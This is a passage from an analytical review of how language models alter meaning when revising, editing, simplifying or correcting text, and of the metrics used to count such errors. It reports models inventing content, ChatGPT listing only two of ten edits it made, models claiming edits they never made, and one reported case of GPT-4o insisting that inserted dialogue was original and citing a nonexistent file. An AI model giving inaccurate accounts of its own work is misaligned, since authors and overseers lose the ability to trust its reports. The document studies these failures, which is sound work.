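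One manuscript in the second part of the study, on mutation rates in mice, had no keywords, but it does not provide a clean comparison. The prompt still contained its title, a different model revised it, and Pividori and Greene do not report checking the revision for invented content.

By version 0.5.2 of the tool, the default model had changed to GPT-4 Turbo. Manubot's notes for that version still list a lack of context as a limitation, because the model revises each paragraph without information from the rest of the manuscript.

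### What the model judges graded

For the 2024 version, Pividori and Greene added a much larger, automated assessment. They ran the tool on four manuscripts and matched each original paragraph with its revision. This gave 194 pairs: 31 from CCC, 63 from PhenoPLIER, 37 from a paper on a software platform called BioChatter, and 63 from the mouse paper, which they call Epistasis.

Two language models judged each pair of paragraphs. Each judge listed the good and bad points of both paragraphs under four headings, then chose the better one or called a tie. Because a judge may favor whichever text comes first, the researchers also swapped the order. They repeated each assessment ten times and averaged the results by section on a scale from −1 (the judge chose the original) to 1 (it chose the revision).

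| | Human reading | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | CCC, PhenoPLIER, the Manubot paper | CCC, PhenoPLIER, BioChatter, Epistasis |
| Model that wrote the revisions | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Who compared the texts | The authors | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo |
| Criteria | Meaning, important details, new and incorrect information, format | Sentence structure, ease of understanding, grammar, spelling |
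| Paragraphs compared | Not stated | 194 |

Both judges preferred the revisions in most sections, but this result does not show whether the revisions contained fabrications, because none of the four criteria concerns whether a revision preserved the original's claims. A clear, grammatical and correctly spelled paragraph about a nonexistent experiment could win on every criterion. Two judges grading 194 pairs ten times each made at least 3,880 verdicts, but all of them concern the prose. The judges also regraded the same revision each time instead of grading a newly generated one, so the repeats do not show how much the revisions themselves would vary.

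The judges sometimes went beyond their instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually preferred PhenoPLIER's original abstract, and its stated reasons included the "detailed explanation" of the approaches. So a judge can detect when a revision has lost substance. But a judge that rewards detail without checking where it came from may also reward details the revising model made up.

Averaging scores by section could hide a fabrication even if a judge caught it. Suppose a results section has 20 paragraphs, and 19 revisions score 0.6 while the one that invents an experiment scores −1. The section would still average 0.52 and appear to be revised successfully.

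Pividori and Greene state that the automated assessments "were consistent with our human evaluations". This is loosely true, since both the authors and the automated judges rated most of the revisions favorably. But the authors read revisions by text-davinci-003, while the judges compared paragraphs by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The one specific agreement that Pividori and Greene describe, on PhenoPLIER's abstract, therefore concerns two different revisions, and suggests that both models handled that abstract badly.

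Agreement on fabrication cannot be assessed because the automated judges never received the invented experiment, the cost formula or the false claim about training. The formula and the false claim both occurred in the Manubot paper, which the automated assessment left out. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have made things up in the 194 revisions. The researchers matched the pairs by hand and could have read them against the four human criteria at the same time, but they report no such reading.

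To test whether the judges agree with people about fabrication, researchers would have to give both the same pairs of original and revised text, including known fabrications such as the CRISPR paragraph, and ask whether the revision makes any claim the original does not support.

The added numbers also made the paper's summary sound stronger. In 2023, Pividori and Greene wrote that the models kept the original meaning "in most cases". In the introduction to the 2024 version, they write that they tested the tool on five manuscripts and "found it maintained the original meaning". People had assessed meaning in only three of the five, and had found several failures in those. The authors used their own tool to revise the paper, so either they or the model may have cut the qualifier.

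### Other readings of edited manuscripts

Later studies used other readers and tools. In *Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field in Science Communication?* (Lingard, Chandritilake and colleagues, 2023), six researchers who are not native speakers of English put 17 of their own paragraphs through the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers judged the edits, and Lingard, a writing scholar, judged them independently. This is better than having only the toolmakers read the edits, because the researchers knew what they had meant and Lingard had no need to defend the text.

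Most edits replaced a word with a synonym. Some of these swaps may have altered claims, and one author objected that "system" and "framework" meant different things in her research. The team told the model not to change a word unless it could explain precisely why the new one was better, but it kept swapping synonyms.

They also found that ChatGPT's own list of changes was too incomplete to replace a diff. In one sentence, it made ten edits but listed only two. The list included a corrected hyphen but left out the most important change, splitting the sentence in two.

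The team took all the paragraphs from introductions and discussions to keep unpublished data confidential. That was sensible, but it mostly excluded the sections where a model could alter a sample size or invent a procedure, so the study offers little evidence about such errors.

Baron (2024), in *AI Editing*, gives clearer examples of altered claims. Baron works for AsiaEdit, a company that edits academic papers, and reports on about 18 months of testing ChatGPT and similar tools. One original sentence describes a study comparing the mental health of medical, nursing and administrative staff in two hospital departments. The edited version describes a different study with different subjects, one that "aims to investigate the pressure emergency physicians face". Another original sentence states that politically appointed ministers develop policy in Hong Kong, and the edit turns this general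 statement into an account of how one particular policy came about.

Both edited sentences are fluent, and a reader without the originals would have no reason to doubt them. Baron found that checking for such changes often used up the time the tool had saved. She also observed that invented citations were less likely in editing than in writing from scratch. Her company sells human editing, and she calls AI "both a threat and an opportunity" for it, so she had some reason to notice the tools' failures. Because she chose the examples and gives no error counts, they show that such changes happened but not how often.

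*Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, by August, Gray and colleagues, compared three edits of eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan researchers. The edits came from a professional copyeditor, the grammar checker Grammarly and a university-hosted version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study came out in February 2026, but the GPT-4o edits date from October 2024.

GPT-4o made 83 edits for readability, of which the team judged 51 improvements, 20 neutral and 12 harmful. The copyeditor made only 21 such edits, of which 19 were improvements. The researchers had told the model to flag any passage whose meaning was unclear and leave it unchanged. The copyeditor flagged seven such passages, and GPT-4o flagged none. August and colleagues report that it instead revised unclear text to fit its own interpretation, which is a likely way to introduce an altered claim.

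Their categories, adapted from a study of grammar checking, were not designed to catch this. They had to add one partway through, when they noticed that the model was deleting references and other key information. They counted ten such deletions, all from one paper, and left them out of the total. They report no count of claims that the model added. There may have been none, or nobody may have been looking for them, and an added claim in good English could pass as an improvement in readability.

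The comparison with the copyeditor also has two limits, which August and colleagues point out. She had the whole manuscripts, while the model received single paragraphs, and the people who graded her edits ran the program she worked for.

Rettberg's blog post *AI copyediting* describes the changes she found when a journal returned her paper after running it through a program called Paperpal. The program had changed "demonym", a word for the people of a place, to "denomination", and the surname "Perez y Perez" to "Perez and Perez". It had also reworded a direct quotation so that its meaning changed. Altering a quotation is especially serious because the revised text attributes words to someone who never wrote them. Rettberg neither built the tool nor chose to use it, which removes one source of bias, but people seldom write blog posts about uneventful copyedits, so such posts probably overrepresent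 errors.

A language model's revisions can also lose a fiction writer's meaning. In The Conversation's *Can ChatGPT edit fiction?*, four professional editors asked ChatGPT to rework a short story according to its own suggestions, and it returned a much shorter and different story. Because they had asked for substantial changes, this is weaker evidence of fabrication than an altered fact in a copyedit.

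Two studies from late 2026 show that the same kinds of change still concern researchers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) catalogs patterns in machine rewrites of scientific text. One category covers procedures, parameters, mechanisms or numbers that the rewrite presents as fact but the original does not state. Added textbook background and dropped details each have a separate category. This improves on the scheme of August and colleagues, which had no category for invented content.

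*Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) explains why a reader has to look beyond the altered words. In its opening example, an AI editor replaces "roughly" with "exactly" in a statement that something contains 1.5 percent water. If the real figure were 1.49 percent, the original could still be right, but the revision would be false. The change is easy to spot with the two sentences side by side, but harder if the editor also adjusts the rest of the passage to fit the new meaning, because the revised paragraph will be internally consistent. Reading whole paragraphs is slow, so researchers who want to cover many texts have turned to other methods. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), for example, compared collections of essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*.

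### Reports from users

People who use language models to revise text at work also report fabricated changes, usually after something has gone wrong. These reports often omit the original text, so readers can't tell what the model added.

In the California appeal *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, and it imposed a $10,000 sanction (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The lawyer said he had drafted the appeal and then asked ChatGPT to "enhance the writing" (Daily Journal, *State court of appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations*). LAist reports that he did not know it would add citations and that he submitted the appeal in July 2023, so the model was an early one.

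If that account is right, ChatGPT filled a finished brief with false quotations when it was supposed to polish it, and Baron's reassuring remark about citations needs a large exception. However, the court established only that the quotations in the filed brief were false, not that they were absent from the draft. Showing that would require comparing the draft with ChatGPT's output.

Lawyers in trouble also have a motive to describe their use of AI as editing, because it sounds more responsible than having a model write the brief. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected such an account in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). The court had identified 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief. The lawyer said that she had used AI only to help organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not find this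 credible and concluded that AI had written a substantial part of the brief, if not all of it. The ruling shows why a user's word is not enough to classify a fabrication as a revision error, though it does not show that the lawyer in *Noland* was wrong about what happened.

Institutional complaints can also omit the altered text. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *AI copy editing crapping?*, quotes a journal's editors, who complain that the publisher Elsevier introduced AI into production without telling them. They say that in 2023 it produced proofs without capital letters on proper nouns, and that AI processing still regularly changes the meaning of manuscripts. The editors had the accepted versions and were well placed to compare them with the proofs. But the quoted passage includes no altered sentence, so readers have to take the claim about changed meanings on trust.

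A post on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT inserted false content + invented source during editing task*, gives readers even less to check. The user reports that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, added a line of dialogue to a document, insisted that it had been there all along and cited a file that did not exist. This may well have happened, but the user provides no original document, revised text or transcript, and quotes only one line of the instructions. That line asks the model to "insert reflections" around a handshake, so the request allowed at least some new content. Without the rest of the instructions, readers can't tell whether the dialogue went beyond what the user wanted.

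The user also claims that the phrase about the handshake triggered a pattern from the model's training, but describes no test of this, such as running the request again with different wording. The model eventually said it had made up the line and the file, but that doesn't help establish what happened. The statement is more output from the same system, and a model may say it made an error when a user presses it, whether or not it did.

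## Counting errors with labels and reference corrections

A careful reader can establish that a model invented an experiment, but anyone deciding whether to use the model also needs to know how often that happens. Calculating an error rate requires a rule for identifying errors and a stated denominator. Some researchers have people or models label each change by type. Others compare the model's edits with an expert's corrections of the same text.

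### What a percentage divides by

In *DocMEdit*, Zeng and colleagues labeled errors in updated Wikipedia documents. They collected article introductions from November 2023 and November 2024, along with sentences that supported the new material, and had models turn the old versions into the new ones. They chose older models, from GPT-2 XL to DeepSeek-V3, so that the new facts would not already be in their training data. The study compared methods that supply these facts by changing the model's parameters with methods that look them up and put them in the prompt.

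Zeng and colleagues then read 100 outputs for each combination of model and method and sorted the faulty ones into four types.

| Error type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model adds nicknames to a biography without any supporting fact | 78.4% |
| Ignored update | The model leaves out a village's former district, although it received the fact | 8.6% |
| Unexpected style change | The model rewords a definition that needed no update | 7.7% |
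| Misunderstood facts | The model should move a town to a different county but describes the county instead | 5.3% |

The 78.4% figure is the share of erroneous outputs that contained a hallucination, not the share of all outputs. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many outputs had errors. If 20 in every 100 did, about 16 of the 100 would contain a hallucination, and if 90 did, about 71 would.

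One type of error can make up a larger share of all errors even when a model improves. Suppose a model makes 20 inventions and misses 20 updates in 100 documents, so half of its errors are inventions. The next version also makes 20 inventions in those documents but misses only five updates. Inventions now make up 80% of its errors, although it is no more likely to invent anything.

The 78.4% figure also combines results from very different models and conditions. In one example, Llama 2 was asked to update a one-sentence article about a rock formation in Newfoundland without being given any new facts. It added outcrops in Quebec and Ontario, with citations. When a retrieval method put the relevant fact in the prompt, the same model added only that fact and the word "Canada". Asking a model to update a text without giving it new facts strongly encourages it to invent some, so the rate depends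 heavily on what the model is given.

The four shares add up to 100%, so each faulty output apparently got one label. A document with nine inventions would then count the same as a document with one. Zeng and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed on the labels.

An automatic measure in the same study has a clearer denominator. A program extracted facts from the parts of each document that should have stayed the same, and the researchers calculated what share survived. DeepSeek-V3 kept 89% to 92%, depending on the method, and Llama 2 kept 35% to 55%. (The paper says that every unedited model lost more than 40%, but its own results show a loss of about 11% for DeepSeek-V3.) This measure detects lost and altered facts, but it would miss an invented sentence at the end of an otherwise intact document.

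### Labeled errors in simplified text

Research on text simplification has used error labels for longer. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) sorted errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions and graded their severity. Insertions and substitutions correspond roughly to added and altered claims, and deletions to omissions. The systems they studied are obsolete, but they also found these errors in human-written simplifications from standard datasets. Reference corrections may contain similar errors, so a model scored against them can earn credit for repeating a human editor's unsupported addition.

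Newer projects have produced many more labels but few new error rates. SimpleText is an annual competition in simplifying scientific text, held at CLEF, a European conference series. In 2025, teams had to detect errors in simplifications submitted by earlier participants. In *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2*, Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues describe two sets of labels for this task, which measure very different things.

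For one set, people checked 2,659 sentences for 14 types of error and found none in 820, or 31%. The other 69% matches the overall error rate in the study of 2024 simplifications described earlier, and the labels are probably the same. So even this "2025" figure describes systems from 2024 or earlier.

For the other set, a program compared each simplified sentence with the source and labeled it "spurious" if more than 10% of its words had no match. By this rule, about 90% of the sentences in the test data were spurious. This can't be a rate of fabrication. A 20-word sentence about a medical trial might replace "mortality" with "death", "participants" with "people" and "RCTs" with "studies". If the program requires identical words, those three replacements would make the sentence spurious. Changing 84 nurses to 48 would alter only one word in 20, so that sentence would not be labeled spurious.

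Vendeville and colleagues conclude that programs can detect such overgeneration with high accuracy, even without the source text. But about 90% of the sentences are labeled spurious, so a program that gave every sentence that label would be right about 90% of the time. They found that sorting errors into detailed types was much harder to automate.

Counting whole invented sentences comes closer to counting fabrications. Of 36 submissions in 2024, 17 produced spurious whole sentences for at least 10% of the input sentences, and seven did so for at least half. In one abstract about enlarging images, the system added that the methods "are designed to help people with mental health problems". The 17 submissions are 47% of the total, but this is a share of competition entries, many of them presumably experimental, and does not measure how likely a simplified sentence is to contain an invention.

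The 2026 competition used medical reviews and five error labels: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes one team's entry. Ungrounded injection is the closest label to an added claim. None of the labels clearly covers an omission or an altered claim, such as "may raise" becoming "raises". An annotator who followed the scheme would presumably mark a sentence with either error as correct, so the error would not show up in the error rate.

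This task scores the detectors, not the models that simplified the text. Condrey's best detector scored 0.81 out of 1, and the leading team's scored 0.82. Condrey also entered a simplification system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which has since been superseded. That system ranked first among those that worked sentence by sentence. But the ranking depends on how closely the wording matches a human-written simplification, so a high rank doesn't show that the system invented little.

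Condrey observes that overgeneration errors tend to cluster near the end of a document, and that once they start, the following sentences are likely to be wrong too. Ten bad sentences may therefore come from a single failure. A model that ruins one document in fifty can have the same error rate per sentence as a model that makes small errors in many documents, although an author would experience the two very differently.

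### Precision, recall and F0.5

With a reference correction, nobody has to classify the model's changes. An expert corrects the original, and a program extracts the expert's edits and the model's edits as two lists. **Precision** is the share of the model's edits that match the expert's. **Recall** is the share of the expert's edits that the model also made. Researchers on grammar correction usually combine precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) into one score, which gives more weight to precision:

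$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times P \times R}{0.25 \times P + R}$$

An invented example sentence reads, "We ask a total of 84 nurses for informations about their sleep, and most was very tired." The expert changes "ask" to "asked", "informations" to "information" and "was" to "were". Three possible revisions would score as follows.

| Revision | Edits | Matching edits | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
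| Corrects all three errors and changes "tired" to "weary" | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Corrects all three errors and changes "84" to "48" | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Corrects two errors and changes nothing else | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The harmless synonym and the false sample size lower the score by the same amount, because the program only checks whether an edit is on the expert's list. Several harmless changes therefore lower it more than one serious error does. A revision that corrected all three mistakes but also swapped three words for synonyms would have an F0.5 of 0.56, well below the score of the revision with 48 nurses.

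The third revision does best even though it leaves "most was very tired" in place. That result is sensible for a language learner, who needs to see real mistakes and can be misled by unnecessary corrections, and for an author who cares more about keeping the text as written than about fixing every error. But neither precision nor F0.5 measures how often a model makes things up.

The expert's list can also leave out valid revisions or include doubtful ones. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, give an example in which a learner writes that students "can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling". The reference changes "away from" to "over", which arguably changes the claim, so a model that faithfully keeps the learner's words loses recall.

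### Over-correction of grammar

Language models have long had a reputation for over-correction, meaning they find most of the real mistakes but also change a lot of acceptable text. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, deliberately encouraged this. They told GPT-3.5, now obsolete, to find as many errors as it could, and dropped an instruction to preserve sentence structure. On a collection of learner essays, recall rose from 51.7% to 54.8% and precision fell from 52.8% to 48.2%. They then trained a smaller model to undo the bad edits. It removed most of them and lost few good ones, raising precision on the collection's test set from 51.9% to 78.0% while lowering recall by less than two points.

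Goto and colleagues get a similar effect without any training. Their method, edit-level majority voting, has one model correct the same sentence eight times. A program splits each result into individual edits and applies only those that occur at least a set number of times. The idea is that a model will correct a missing article nearly every time but reword a sentence differently on each run.

The gains were largest on web pages that contained few errors. With ordinary decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, only 19.8% of the edits by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the reference. Keeping only the edits that appeared in all eight versions raised precision to 37.9% but lowered recall from 61.5% to 33.1%. In the sunshine example, the model also appended irrelevant text about a new employee under ordinary decoding, and a threshold of two was enough to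 remove it.

Voting should work well against random inventions, but it probably does little against consistent ones. If a model "corrects" a surprising figure to a familiar one on every run, voting keeps the change. Goto and colleagues found that frequent edits match the reference more often, but they measured this for grammar, not for facts.

Their results also show how strongly precision depends on the text. The same Llama model had a precision of 52.3% on learner essays, which have more errors, and 19.8% on the web pages. Much of such a gap can come simply from the number of real mistakes in the text. Suppose a model corrects every real mistake and adds two needless edits to each page. Its precision is 80% on a page with eight mistakes but only 50% on a page with two. A score from error-filled essays will therefore overstate the model's precision on a nearly finished manuscript.

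Larger commercial models over-correct too. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, along with four smaller models. When asked simply to correct grammar and spelling, the models had high recall, but their precision was often below 45%. Telling them to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase improved F0.5 for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, whose score changed little. The instruction also lowered recall by 6 to 22 points, so the models left more real mistakes uncorrected.

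Putting many unrelated sentences in one prompt reduced the editing further. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 33.8% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 50.5% when it received 120 together. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input leaves the model less attention for each sentence, but they did not test this. They used shuffled, independent sentences, so the results might differ for connected prose.

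Their best setup, with Gemini 3.1-Pro, reached a precision of 82.3% on the essay test set, about the same as the best model trained specifically for the task. More than one in six of its edits were not in the reference. Some of those are probably valid alternatives, most are presumably harmless, and a few may change what the learner meant. The score does not show how many fall into each group. Karpo and Chernodub ran each setup only once, and the three companies have since released newer models.

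### Text with nothing to correct

Researchers can avoid disputes about valid alternatives by giving the model text that needs no correction. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLFEC* as part of a test of Chinese professional writing on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They planted language and factual errors in most of the paragraphs but left some clean. Any edit to a clean paragraph counts as over-editing, however reasonable it looks.

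Each model was tested in several setups. In the two-stage setup, the model first corrected the language, then searched the web for evidence and corrected the facts. In the agent setup, it listed things to check and worked through them one at a time. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, in edits per 100 characters.

| Setup | Clean paragraphs | Paragraphs with both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
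| Correct number of edits | 0 | 0.72 |
| One prompt, no search | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Language first, then facts with search | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Language and facts together, with search | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Agent | 0.39 | 0.78 |

The two-stage setup's unrounded rate on clean text, 1.154 edits per 100 characters, is the highest in the study. Paragraphs average 466 characters, so the setup made an average of about five edits per paragraph where none were needed. One edit can cover several characters, so the rate is not the share of characters changed, although Kai and colleagues describe it as more than one character in a hundred. The setup also made nearly as many edits to clean paragraphs as to faulty ones. A different model, GLM-4.7, had the lowest rate on clean text, 0.15, when working as an agent. The study does not cover newer versions of several of its models.

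Real mistakes that the researchers missed in the clean paragraphs could explain only a small part of the result. When Kai and colleagues checked professional texts, mainly from government websites, with three commercial proofreading products, they found an average of about four confirmed errors per 10,000 characters, or 0.04 per 100, far below 1.15.

Kai and colleagues report that models often justified needless edits with vague reasons such as "more formal" or "more standard", which suggests that many of the edits were matters of taste. But the edit rate counts a replaced comma and a replaced dosage equally, so it does not show how many edits were fabricated changes. To find out, someone would have to label the edits to the clean paragraphs, which would take little work because there would be no legitimate corrections to separate out first.

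On the faulty paragraphs, Kai and colleagues accept only edits that exactly match a single reference, which they acknowledge can penalize valid corrections. The reference also includes corrections of fact, such as raising a maximum fine from 300,000 to 500,000 yuan to match an amended law. If a model supplies the new figure from memory, the edit is a fabricated change, but the test still counts it as correct.

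The study also shows why raw agreement between annotators can mislead. Two people judged whether errors looked natural or artificial, and they agreed on 84% of the planted errors and 80% of the real ones. But both called most of the real errors natural, so they would have agreed on about 73% of them by chance alone. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.61 for the planted errors and only 0.25 for the real ones.

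### Excess changes in code

Research on code provides one of the few estimates of how often scoring against a reference unfairly penalizes a valid revision. *When Models Edit Too Much* planted one or two small bugs in working functions, so the smallest repair was known in advance. It measured the size of a repair as the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is the size of the model's repair minus the size of the smallest one. If the smallest repair changes 1 token in 100 and the model changes 20, the excess is 0.19.

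The average excess was 0.195 when the researchers only asked the models to fix the function. It fell to 0.131 when they also asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, and the models fixed slightly more bugs. A similar instruction is easy to try with prose, but the benefit may not carry over.

The researchers then audited 100 working repairs with a large excess, without knowing which model had made each one. Of the cases they could decide, 82.3% contained clearly unnecessary edits. The other 17.7% were valid alternative fixes, even though the reference was carefully built. The share of valid alternatives is probably higher for prose, where there are many more acceptable ways to write a sentence and no tests to confirm that the new version still works.

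In a separate comparison, three experienced programmers judged pairs of repairs. They agreed well about which repair was more faithful to the original (0.85 on the same chance-corrected scale) and somewhat less about which was easier to review (0.69).

### Edits that a model claims but does not make

To count a model's false descriptions of its edits, someone has to check each edit it lists against the original and revised texts. Labels on the revised text and reference corrections won't catch these errors. Raunak, Sharaf and colleagues made an early attempt at such a check in *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing* (2023). They had two OpenAI models, both now long obsolete, propose improvements to a machine translation and then write the improved version. People checked how many of the proposed edits appeared in it. GPT-4 did much better than the model before it but still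 sometimes proposed edits that it did not make.

A count like this misses edits that a model makes but does not mention. In the case study by Lingard and her colleagues, ChatGPT made ten edits to a sentence and listed two. If both listed edits were real, the model would score perfectly on the measure that Raunak and his colleagues used. A complete count would need both the share of claimed edits that the model made and the share of its actual edits that it reported.

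No comparable count seems to exist for the models of 2025 and 2026. Some newer systems instead use software to prevent the mismatch. The agent that Kai and colleagues built has to submit each correction to a tool, which rejects it if the quoted passage is missing from the original, occurs more than once or would stay the same after the edit. The final list can therefore contain only changes that the software can make. The tool does not check the model's reason for a change, so a change of style can still be listed as an error correction.

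## Experiments with planted errors and reversible edits

Labeling every change in a revision is slow, and comparing the revision with a reference correction can penalize good changes. Experimenters can avoid both problems by designing tasks whose right answer they know in advance. They can plant an error in a text and check whether it survives the revision, or they can ask for an edit and then its reverse, which should restore the original document. A program can score either test, but it will detect only the kinds of error the experimenters planned for.

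### Planting false names

Li and colleagues planted false names in 1,000 texts from Wikipedia, then asked eight models (five from OpenAI and three small Llama models from Meta) to summarize the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. Rephrasing is the revision task here, and its prompt told the models to preserve the meaning.

Kai and colleagues had also planted errors, but they wanted the models to correct them. In this experiment, the model should leave the false name alone, so restoring the true one counts as a fabricated change.

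The researchers produced the false names in two ways. In the noise method, a program takes the embedding of the true name, computed by an older language model called BERT, and adds random noise to it:

$$\hat{v} = v + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $v$ is the embedding, $\delta$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise (0.1 in the main tests). The program then replaces the name with the word in BERT's vocabulary whose embedding is closest to $\hat{v}$. "Einstein" might become "Bohr", another theoretical physicist, with weak noise and "Neumann" with stronger noise. A name of several words always becomes a single word, so some substitutes probably read oddly.

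In the other method, GPT-4o picks the substitute. It is instructed to choose a name of the same type that is not a synonym and has a similar length and capitalization, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein". These substitutes should fit the sentence better and be harder to notice.

Next, a program searches each output for the true name and the false one, which gives four possible outcomes. These are the results for GPT-4o, as percentages of the planted names.

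| Outcome | Summary, noise | Summary, GPT-4o's substitutes | Rephrasing, noise | Rephrasing, GPT-4o's substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored (true name only) | 5.35 | 2.11 | 10.47 | 2.28 |
| Kept (false name only) | 10.66 | 18.71 | 41.62 | 51.80 |
| Both names | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| Neither name | 83.34 | 78.32 | 46.33 | 44.02 |

Li and colleagues call the first outcome "harmful factuality". When an output contains both names, the model may be correcting the text openly. In one of their examples, the text calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, and the model writes that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest. This is still unfaithful to the text, but the author can see the correction. In other cases, the model treats the two names as different people or things and invents a connection between them.

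### Names that drop out

The restoration rate in summaries is only 5.35% largely because summaries leave out most names, and a model can neither keep nor restore a name it never mentions. If we exclude the cases in which neither name appeared (the last row of the table), GPT-4o restored 32% of the names planted with the noise method. The 5.35% rate is still the chance that a summary will silently correct a planted error.

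The same adjustment reverses the comparison between tasks. GPT-4o restored 10.47% of names in rephrasing and 5.35% in summaries, but the rate was higher in rephrasing only because rephrased text keeps more names. Among names that appeared in the output in either form, it restored 20% in rephrasing and 32% in summaries.

Omission also explains much of the apparent effect of a name's position in the text. In summaries, GPT-4o restored the original name for 11.81% of the names planted in the first quarter of a text, 2.35% of those in the middle half and 0.97% of those in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to early tokens, or that Wikipedia articles put their most important information first. The second explanation seems stronger, because summaries mentioned far fewer of the late names. When cases in which neither the original nor the planted name appeared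 are excluded, the rates are 41%, 31% and 21%, and the difference between the first and last quarters falls from twelvefold to twofold.

Repeated names probably explain some of the remaining effect of position. Li and colleagues reran part of the analysis, using GPT-4o's substitutes, without names that occurred more than once in a text. The restoration rate fell from 4.39% to 1.67% for early names and stayed at 0.64% for late ones. They conclude that the trend holds, since early names still have the highest rate. But if we also exclude the omitted names, the rates are about 7% for early names, 8% for middle ones and 7% for late ones, so the effect of position almost disappears in this version of the test.

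The paper describes its procedure in two slightly different ways, and it is unclear whether a false name also replaced later mentions of the true one. If the true name remained there, a model could have copied it from further down the page. The change would then have support in the original and reflect a defensible reading of an inconsistent text.

The overall figures for rephrasing look wrong. With GPT-4o's substitutes, neither name appeared in about 6% of cases, whether the name was early, middle or late in the text, but the overall figure was 44%. An average can't lie so far outside the figures that make it up, so the overall run must have differed in some way that the paper does not explain. The adjusted rates agree much better. With the noise method, GPT-4o restored 20% of the names that appeared overall, and between 21% and 24% by position. With its own substitutes, it restored 4% overall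 and between 3% and 5% by position. These adjusted rates are probably the most reliable result for revision.

The results of these experiments also depend heavily on the kind of error planted. GPT-4o was about five times as likely to restore a name after the noise method as after a careful substitution, presumably because an odd word in the middle of a sentence is easier to recognize as a mistake than a well-chosen false name.

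"Neither name" is also an imperfect label for omission. If the text says Bohr where it should say Einstein, the program puts a revision that says "the physicist" in the same group as one that says "Heisenberg". The first adds no false claim, but the second makes a new claim that is both false and unfaithful to the text. The experiment therefore misses some of the worst unsupported changes, and someone would have to read a sample of that group to estimate how many.

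### Model size and a simple instruction

Larger models generally restored more names. In rephrasing with the noise method, the rate was 1.21% for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), 2.60% for one with 3 billion and 5.44% for one with 8 billion. It was 2.39% for GPT-4o-mini and 10.47% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues reason that larger models store more facts and so detect more errors, which is plausible. The trend also appears in the adjusted rates, so it doesn't depend on omissions.

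Some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, are exceptions. In rephrasing, o1 restored only 0.45% of the names, the lowest rate of any model, while the presumably smaller o4-mini restored 4.98%. In summaries, o4-mini had the highest rate of all eight models for each kind of planted error. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are less prone to this error, but that fits o1 much better than o4-mini.

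When the researchers told the models to "only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and not their own knowledge, the restoration rate in summaries roughly halved for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with the noise method. They report this result only for summaries, so a similar benefit for rephrasing is possible but not certain.

Models are more likely to show this behavior on Wikipedia text because so much of it is in their training data. A model can restore Einstein's name because that data mentions him many times. If the error were in the number of nurses in an unpublished study, the model would have no way to recover the correct number, so the error would probably remain or be replaced by a different one. The rates also apply only to names that are already false. A draft with few mistakes gives a model few chances to correct them, although the model may still wrongly "correct" a surprising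 but true statement. This experiment did not test that possibility.

All eight models are now out of date. Newer models presumably know more, which could lead to more restorations, but they may also be better at following an instruction to preserve meaning. Without a new test, there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

### Editing a document and undoing the edit

A planted error tests one claim at a time. To find damage anywhere in a document, Laban and colleagues built DELEGATE-52, a test in which every edit has an exact reverse. They adapted the idea from machine translation, where researchers translate a sentence into another language and back.

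One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a nonprofit organization. Researchers first ask the model to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, they give it those files and ask it to merge them into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. If an expense is missing, or $40 has become $400, the final ledger will differ from the original, so researchers can detect the error without preparing a correct set of category files.

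A plain comparison of the two texts would penalize harmless differences, such as an extra space. The researchers therefore wrote a program for each type of document that extracts its contents and compares them. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Suppose that the steps and tips come back intact but the ingredient list scores only 0.8. The recipe then scores

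$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.92$$

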